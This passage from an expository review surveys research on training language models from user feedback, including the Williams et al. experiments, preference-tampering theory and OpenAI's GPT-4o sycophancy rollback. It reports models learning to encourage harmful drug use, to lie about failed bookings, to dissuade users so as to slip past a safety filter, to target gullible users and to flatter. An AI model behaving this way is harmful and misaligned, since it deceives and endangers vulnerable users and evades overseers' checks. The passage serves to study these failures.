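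The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8 even with the filtered data. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying several values on this model and then used the same rate for the others, which may inflate this model's result. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval.

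The replies in the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so SDPO was training a model on text that the model hadn't written. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the update. They also checked that the gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT. When they trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the recorded replies, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9. The difference must come from the users' reactions, or at least from the comparison that SDPO makes with them.

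### Adapting to one simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to an individual. In one test, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's reactions and judged the results. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200.

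In another test, the user's preferences flipped to their opposites after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. A third test introduced three preferences in turn (no emojis, no filler praise, and short answers with little formatting), with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as both the user and the judge. Qwen3-8B kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, but all three call for plainer replies, so learning one is unlikely to undo the others.

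These users were more helpful than typical users because they were instructed to comment on every reply, and only on how well it matched their preferences. In WildChat, messages with feedback are about as common as opening messages, so a typical person would need around 50 multi-turn conversations to supply 50 feedback messages, and many of those would be about mistakes in the content. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so a model whose replies became shorter and less accurate could still have won.

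A developer could instead put a description of the user in the prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with the exact profile given to the simulated user, and SDPO did as well as the prompt and sometimes better. This may be because repeated training pushes a style further than one instruction does. The researchers suggest that interactions convey preferences that are hard to put into words, but that is less likely because the simulated user's preferences came entirely from the written profile.

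SDPO's real advantage in this comparison is that nobody had to write a profile, but a profile works from the first message, and the user can correct it without waiting for more training. Training and profiles also work together. In Jin and colleagues' results, adding a persona to the prompt made the untrained Llama slightly worse overall, but it raised the model trained on rewrites, which had learned to use a persona, from 52.0% to 54.9%.

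### Learning from information the user hadn't given yet

Rewriting and self-distillation both use the next message to improve the previous reply, and that message may contain something the assistant couldn't have known. Suppose the assistant asks which Cambridge the user means, and the user answers "the one in England". Given that answer, the model has no reason to ask, so SDPO gives the question a negative advantage. Training then makes the model less likely to ask the next time it doesn't know which city the user means. Rewriting has the same flaw if the classifier counts the user's answer as feedback. The benchmarks above can't detect this problem, because the user never answers a question in any of them.

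Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of hindsight can do harm. For conversations in which the user was dissatisfied, they had GPT-4o-mini write a better reply, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's feedback. They then trained two older 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies. As a control, they trained the models on new replies to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results for WildChat.

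| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, feedback not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, feedback used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short conversations, each with two questions fixed in advance. It lowered both models' scores on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, also with fixed transcripts. Vicuna ended up below its starting point. The same happened on WildBench with a second set of conversations, LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare models.

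One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already clear. A model trained to satisfy wishes that users haven't expressed may follow their actual instructions less closely. A comparison of the replies is consistent with this. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the original request scored the reply written with the feedback higher in just 19% of comparisons. When it was also given the feedback, that rose to 48%, which is still no advantage.

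These results don't refute the other two methods, because Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate whole replies, whereas SDPO can penalise individual tokens and RLHI filters its pairs and compares each rewrite with a worse reply. But Kleine Buening and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, with the clearest gains on short general requests and losses on hard ones. Testing SDPO on WildBench would be a useful check.

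### Using dissatisfaction alone

Users rarely praise a model, and training on their praise can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that praise in LMSYS often came from users encouraging a model to continue with a harmful task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, therefore train only on dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations they used and satisfaction in 5%.

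DRIFT uses the reply that the user disliked as the rejected example. The current model writes the preferred reply, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred replies for the next round. If the model wrote both replies, they would become more alike as training went on, and their updates would largely cancel out. Keeping the rejected reply fixed avoids this. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal doesn't vanish, but they assume that a minimum share of pairs stay different enough, which is most of what they need to prove.

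After two rounds on all the data, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14B version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. In a longer run, the 7B model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9 points after two rounds, but by only 3 when corrected for reply length.

DRIFT improved results on the benchmark where Liu and colleagues' models got worse. However, what users said may have contributed little to the gains. When the model wrote the preferred replies without seeing the user's complaint, the results were nearly as good. Wang and colleagues also got similar gains from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores the replies and no users are involved. The models may mainly have learned to prefer their own replies to those of an older ChatGPT. Running DRIFT with randomly chosen ChatGPT replies as the rejected examples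 would show how much users' dissatisfaction adds.

### When learning on the job decays

Apart from SDPO's tests with simulated users, these experiments train on a fixed collection of old conversations. A deployed assistant could keep learning from new ones, and then each round of training would affect the conversations used in the next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with small Qwen3 models that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study used simulated users and covers 127 runs of up to a year.

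In most runs, the model shopped on a simulated website and was scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests. When a model trained on attempts the benchmark had confirmed as good, its score rose from about 13 to 63 within two weeks. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose for about a week and then declined. Models that also received the user's reaction peaked at an average score of 52 around the sixth day and had fallen to 5 after a year.

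Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model with fixed weights that reads only the user's request and reaction. With users who sometimes gave up politely, three of five runs collapsed on the first day. In one case, the assistant bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying before leaving. The judge gave this the top score, and the model learned to repeat the failure. On the first night a model had only a few lessons, so one bad lesson could make up most of its training.

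A revised judge first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and ignores the reaction if not. With this judge, four of five runs reached scores between 53 and 60 by day 14, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all their lessons were correct, but they had only about two a day, compared with 20 for the model that learned from confirmed outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell, and suggests limiting the confirmed-outcomes model to two lessons a day to see whether having so few lessons is the cause.

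Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users are mistaken. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database where the agent made its changes, so they often thanked it for work it hadn't done. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The 1.7B model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days of learning from accepted conversations. The rate still fell to 13% when the model learned only from confirmed successes. Most of those came from airline tasks, so some of the loss may come from forgetting rather than from training on failures.

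These models are tiny by current standards, and on the shopping site they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. Larger models may judge themselves better, but they still can't learn from a user's reaction what the user didn't know. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's judgment only where the user can check the result, and otherwise relying on outcomes that a program can verify.

### Who replies and who leaves

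A method that learns from the user's next message learns nothing from users who don't send one. Suppose 100 people get a long answer. Sixty are happy and leave, 30 ask for something shorter, and ten give up in irritation. Every follow-up in the records asks for a shorter answer, so a model trained on them will shorten its replies for everyone, although most people liked the long one. The records can't distinguish the 60 happy people from the ten irritated ones, because neither group sent another message.

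SDPO does not correct for this, and its training data excludes about 6,000 WildFeedback conversations because they ended after one reply. Jin and colleagues' persona-based scoring covers requests without a follow-up, but the personas come from people who wrote enough to reveal their preferences. Only 1,268 users contributed to the training on rewrites. Training on the same amount of data from ten talkative users gave worse results, which is a reason for developers to limit each person's share of the data.

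A model can learn from what people do instead of what they say. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent that trains on real shopping sessions and uses the item the customer bought as the reward. This part of the training uses only sessions that end in a purchase, so it excludes customers who left because nothing suited them. Kongsilp points out that returns and cancellations could reveal failures the customer didn't notice at first, though only after a delay.

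Users who do reply may not be commenting on the model's last response. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that SDPO's advantages stay close to zero when the user changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email. Relevant messages can still be ambiguous. When a user asks for a more formal email, SDPO penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick", and the researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails for this user in future. The user may have wanted that, or may have needed a formal tone only for that recipient. Liu and colleagues add that feedback sometimes refers to an earlier response, but their method always applies it to the latest one.

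### Privacy and malicious feedback

WildChat's users explicitly agreed to share their conversations for research, which most users of commercial assistants do not do. Hiding their IP addresses doesn't remove names or medical details that people type into the chat. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such dialogues could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance but don't specify what these should involve. Kongsilp's design keeps the conversations and the training on the user's device. Even there, a user who deletes a message they regret can't easily remove its effect on the weights.

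Users can also use feedback to change the model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that SDPO can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the user's next message, to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but haven't tested this. Jin and colleagues rely on their reward-model filter to remove harmful feedback. Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT didn't make models more toxic or easier to talk into harmful answers, though their data came from ordinary use, not a coordinated attack.

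The damage from such feedback depends on whether users share model weights. An attacker mostly spoils their own assistant if each user has separate weights, but with shared weights, a group of users who keep objecting to a safety question could stop the model from asking other users that question.

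## Theory and experiments on systems that influence the preferences they learn from

A model's replies can influence the users whose feedback trains it. A system that learns from ratings can therefore raise its training score either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, believe or do so that they rate it higher.

### Preferences the system can change

Carroll and colleagues describe each moment by the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, θ. Each θ has its own reward function:

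next step: T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that action a leads to world s′ and state of mind θ′

score: R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of that step to a person in state of mind θ

They call this a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback can't distinguish them. Adding θ to the state lets a system predict how its actions will change the person, but it doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate those actions.

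In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the assistant either shows him one at each step, which makes or keeps him a believer, or shows none, which returns him to his original outlook. The scores are:

| Action | Judged by original Bob | Judged by Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show a conspiracy theory | −100 | +100 |
| Show none | +10 | −100 |

The scores for showing none come from another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She hates the nudge when she is tired but welcomes it once she has energy.

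Over three steps, starting with original Bob, the best action depends on which Bob counts:

| Preferences that count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 30 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 30 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Many people would want to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but her case has the same numbers as his, so no rule based only on those numbers can do both.

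### Eight objectives and their failures

To say that a system influenced someone, you need to know how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing, a baseline that is hard to define for a chatbot because every reply does something. They then consider eight rules for deciding whose preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the system | Main failure |
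|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current preferences at each step | Permits influence that makes people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Permits any influence that people end up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can hold people to old preferences, or push them into lives they dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still permit harmful influence |
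| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Too cautious, and often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, looking one step ahead | Permits influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still change the person |
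| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Too cautious, and often allows only doing nothing |

Under initial reward, a system can still change the person while pursuing a goal, even though it gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps pushing because only his original ambition counts. Final reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward also push him into poetry, as does privileged reward if someone privileges the ambition.

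Initial reward can also prevent changes that a person would welcome. If Bob were a believer when training began, the system would keep him a believer, and would pull him back if he lost interest on his own. Retraining on fresh feedback might not help, because Bob would keep asking for more of the same. For the same reason, giving less weight to his old preferences would only make the assistant learn his new taste faster.

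Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be changed to raise one version's rating without lowering another's. In four of their five worked examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries more and still misses his target. The rule compares policies by one fixed set of preferences at a time, so it doesn't account for the harm of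 making him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The example suggests that even unanimous approval isn't a reliable sign that influence is harmless.

Even if Bob and Charlie each have one true set of preferences, Carroll and colleagues argue that finding it would require either correcting for every bias in the person's feedback, which earlier work showed to be impossible in general, or questioning the person in a state of perfect knowledge and calm that nobody reaches. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so more accurate learning wouldn't remove the need to choose whose preferences count.

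Existing training methods make this choice implicitly. Carroll and colleagues liken click-maximising recommender systems to optimising real-time reward. They liken standard RLHF to optimising final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Training on simulated conversations with a reward model learned beforehand is closest to optimising initial reward.

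### Longer horizons and short-sighted training

The horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its score. With real-time reward and a horizon of H steps, Bob's totals are:

always show: −100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100H − 200

never show: 10H

Showing conspiracy theories wins from the third step onwards. If original Bob had rated the first theory at −1,000, it would win from the thirteenth step. A stronger objection only delays when influence wins, because the benefit keeps adding up after a one-time penalty.

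Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than the best average without it, then influence is the best policy for any long enough horizon. Bob might object more strongly if he knew how long the influence would last, but Bob the believer could then raise his own ratings to match, and each could keep responding to the other in this way indefinitely.

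This seems to favour short-sighted training. With a horizon of one step and real-time reward, the assistant leaves original Bob alone, because that earns a reward of 10 and influencing him earns −100. A short-sighted system also never learns influence that takes several steps to work. But if Bob already believes, the same system keeps giving him content that fits his belief.

A recommender that optimizes only the next step also keeps choosing clickbait, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust only later. A system that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

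The timing of the rating also matters. If Bob rates the assistant after the conspiracy theory has convinced him, the assistant scores 100 in a single step, compared with 10 for showing him no conspiracy theory. Users press "thumbs up" after reading a reply, so one exchange may be enough to reward influence.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on conversations of only one or two exchanges. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

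1. The model talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down".
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single good or bad examples instead of pairs, updates the model.

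| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by drugs, gambling, theft or violence | Encouragement | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
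| Politics | Asks a leading question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some advice conversations and in its strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the results. In a follow-up where half the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the rate of harmful replies to those users reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Williams and colleagues estimate that the highest rate they could have measured across all topics was about 85%, because the judge often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful.

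In sample replies from the conference version (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), the trained model told a chef who had once overdosed to take a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make a huge difference.

The results don't depend on one model or algorithm. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and simply training a model to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly. The behaviour also spread between settings. A model trained only on advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

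Short-sighted training therefore didn't prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. Their experiments leave open whether longer horizons make influence worse in language models, as the theory predicts for real-time reward.

The experiments also don't show a system changing what people want. The chef was already tempted, and the user with no reservation still wanted a table. Williams and colleagues call the model's behavior feedback gaming, because it exploits faults in how users rate the model. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly enough that a false belief about a booking also counts as a change in it, but these users never acquire a new taste or value.

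### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

In the main therapy experiment, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users with users who rated responsible advice highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. In an online post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share. In a service with 100 million users, 2% would be two million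 people.

The way they selected examples may have helped. The "thumbs up" set holds the best-rated 6.25% of conversations. If the simulation ranks all conversations together, as in the published algorithm, and the gameable 2% give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. A real product may collect a larger or smaller share of its ratings from vulnerable people.

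The model could learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. Williams and colleagues ran several follow-ups with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than when the notes described them as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

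In another follow-up, both kinds of user started with identical notes and messages, so only the rest of the conversation could show which users were gameable. The model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model can therefore mistake people for gameable users and harm them, even though their own ratings would never have encouraged harmful replies.

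### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores were often close to the original model's even when every user in training was gameable, and matched them when 2% were.

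The model had learned to be harmful in particular situations, such as when a user seemed gullible and wanted permission to relapse, or when there was a failed booking to hide. These tests contain no such situations, so the model looked normal. A reader of the online post suggested including the notes on gameable users in safety tests. The researchers expected much worse scores from this, and thought developers could feasibly run such tests periodically on the stored notes of all users, although some harmful behaviour would probably still go undetected.

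Reading a model's reasoning is another possible check. Williams and colleagues told a trained therapy model to write out its reasons before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine, and the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting a user. Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, so a well-meaning explanation isn't good evidence that the model is safe.

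### Safety data and filters

One remedy was to mix safety examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

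Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. No version was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harm, but it failed in two ways.

In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. In the conversations that passed, users rated slightly more encouraging replies higher, and the model's replies eventually became more encouraging than any it had trained on. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Removing harmful examples is therefore not enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

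In booking and advice, the judge missed subtler behaviour. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding errors was deception. With the filter in place, the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. A user would eventually discover a false booking but might never realise that the model had talked them out of a trip. The filter that Jin and colleagues use on real conversations faces the same risk.

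The judge could still be useful outside training. It detected most harmful therapy replies, so a developer could use it to block them before users see them. If the judge rejects nearly everything during a training run, that should also alert the developer. If only 2% of users are gameable, however, rejections might stay rare overall, and the developer would have to notice that they were concentrated in one group.

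### Later ratings and less knowledge of the user

Asking for ratings after the consequences are known would remove some of the reward for deception. A user who rates the assistant after arriving at the restaurant will penalise a false booking. The delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear, since the transplant patient felt fine on the day of the missed dose. Delayed ratings also wouldn't catch an assistant that talks users out of booking, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

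Delaying feedback doesn't help when the system has changed the person's standards. Bob the believer would give the assistant the top rating however late he rated it. Late feedback can correct a mistaken belief about what happened, but detecting the change in Bob requires a record of what he wanted earlier or the judgement of someone the system hasn't influenced.

Developers could also limit what the model knows about the people who rate it. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about them individually and can use only tricks that work on raters in general. But the follow-up with identical openings shows that hiding a user's notes wouldn't be enough. Williams and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate model would make the exploitation worse.

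Another option is to ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome. Diana might authorise nudges when she is tired, and Bob might rule out conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express such wishes, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the change from one state of mind to another. The calculation could then include Bob's earlier wishes, but someone would still have to decide when he may revoke them.

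### The objection that the feedback was artificial

The simulated settings make bad behaviour unusually rewarding. The booking tool always fails, and users who do something harmful have a good experience. A version of Llama supplied most of the ratings, so the trained model may partly have learned that rater's quirks. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour is enough for a model to learn it, and that some real users probably do reward validation, judge too soon or fail to notice errors.

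The 2% result is a good answer to the objection that most users give sensible feedback, but it covers only the therapy setting. The simulation also built in the other conditions for targeting, since its gameable users all rewarded the same kind of harmful reply and could be identified from their notes or messages. Real vulnerable people may rate inconsistently, want different things or rarely rate replies at all. But a company would have far more data than the researchers and possibly better algorithms, which could make weaker patterns easier to exploit.

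The experiments show that training on ratings can make a safety-trained model harm a recognisable minority of users without anyone intending it, and that common tests can miss this. They don't show how often it happens. Estimating that would require data on how many real users reward harmful replies and how often those users rate such replies, and evidence from deployed products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

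## Trials with people and evidence from deployed products

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in two posts within a week of withdrawing it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so this change in training reached far more people than any experiment does. The posts include no figures from the company's training runs or tests, so outsiders can't check its explanation of what went wrong.

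### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

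Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. So did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new model while the company tracks measures such as ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

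The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to get those ratings by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. The testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI reports, and it didn't depend on whether users liked the replies.

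### An explanation without a controlled comparison

OpenAI said in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post a few days later was more cautious. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

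To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the ratings, and with and without the other changes. Neither post reports such a comparison. The ratings may have caused most of the harm, or they may have been harmless until the main signal lost influence. Williams and colleagues' simulations show that ratings alone can teach a model to validate users in harmful ways, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

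Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, and to offer users a choice of personalities. The posts are statements of intent and don't show how far the company followed through.

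Like delayed ratings, a measure of long-term satisfaction could detect flattery that people come to regret, but not flattery that has changed what they want.

### Training on whether people come back

A company can measure long-term appeal from users' behaviour, without asking for ratings. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, an undated company essay, covers AI companions, roleplay and interactive fiction. Kaon says it added to its reward how long users read, whether they keep chatting and whether they return. It did so because the models that won comparisons of single replies often failed to win on retention.

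In an experiment that Kaon calls representative, the new reward raised the number of messages sent by 22.7% and chat time by 22.5%. Retention of new users after seven days rose by 14.6%, with a margin of 3.9 points. This is probably a relative increase, so a product that kept 10% of new users for a week would now keep about 11.5%. Kaon measured these results itself, without outside review, and hasn't said how many users took part, how long the trial ran or what the comparison model was.

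Kaon makes some of its training pairs from two points in the same conversation. For example, turn 10 becomes the negative example if the user reads quickly and the conversation is getting worse, and turn 20 becomes the positive one if the user reads slowly and stays engaged. Kaon argues that this isolates the quality of the replies, because the user, the character and the earlier conversation are the same. But turn 20 follows ten more exchanges, and the user may be reading slowly because the story has reached an exciting point. Pairs from users who ask the model to try again give a better comparison, since both replies follow the same transcript, but they come only from people who cared enough to ask.

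All the published results measure use. A model could hold people's attention with padding, so Kaon counts reading time only when a reply passes a separate quality check. The company also withdraws a model if conversations get longer while fewer people return. These rules guard against poor writing but not against use that people later regret. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening counts as a success whether the conversations help them or replace time with friends.

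### Preferences from mouse and eye movements

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested how well reading behaviour predicts which reply a person prefers. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 59 of them. Participants picked topics that interested them, asked at least three questions about each, and rated the replies. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, they compared replies from two models side by side. About ten times a second, the study website recorded the mouse position and estimated from the webcam where the participant was looking.

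A reward model that used only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used readers' mouse and eye movements reached 64%. Mouse movements contributed more than eye movements, partly because people have to move the mouse over a long reply to scroll. Eye movements mattered more for short replies.

The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features from all their data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. The sample is also narrow, since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. The researchers then trained eight language models with DPO on the predicted preferences. They report that reply quality improved by 0.35 on their scale, compared with 0.12 when the predictions came from text alone.

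Such signals could partly solve the problem of silent users. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give ratings, whereas almost everyone who gets a long reply has to scroll. But people may linger over a reply because it interests them or because it confuses them. Scrolling data also raises the same question of consent as chat records, and users might not realise that their scrolling can train the model.

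### CollabLLM with 201 writers

When people are asked about a whole conversation, researchers don't have to infer their opinions from how they read. Wu and colleagues did this for CollabLLM, the assistant they had trained on simulated continuations of each conversation. They asked 201 Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each worker used one of three versions without knowing which: the trained model, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, or the untrained model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. Unlike the participants in Suh and colleagues' study, the workers stayed with one assistant throughout, so their ratings cover the conversation that assistant produced.

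On scales from 1 to 10, participants rated the interaction every three turns and again at the end, when they also rated the document. CollabLLM's documents averaged 8.50. Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 57% gave their document at least 9 and 64% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 39% and 43% of those who used the untrained model. Interaction ratings for the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those for the other two rose. Participants finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, or about three minutes sooner on a task that took 28 minutes on average.

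Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which appears to be the percentage-point difference between the shares of people in each group who scored their document 9 or above. The shares who gave a score of 8 or above were nearly equal, at 91% for CollabLLM and 89% for the untrained model. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, chance could just barely explain the difference in top document scores. Chance is a slightly less likely explanation for the difference in engagement.

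The trial confirms the direction of the simulated gains for writing, but it didn't test coding or maths. It also exposes an error in how the simulation measured efficiency. With simulated users, the prompted model produced 12% fewer tokens per writing task than the untrained one, but the published time savings imply that people took about 6% longer with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary questions, which take up people's time but add few tokens.

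The instructions also made participants behave somewhat like the simulated user. Participants wrote private notes before they started, and the researchers told them not to paste in all the notes at once and to answer the assistant's questions. Many real users would share everything immediately or ignore the questions. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so an assistant had no advantage if it could finish the job in four.

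The trial left out the versions trained on immediate rewards, so its results support CollabLLM's training as a whole but can't show that people appreciated the looking ahead in particular.

### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

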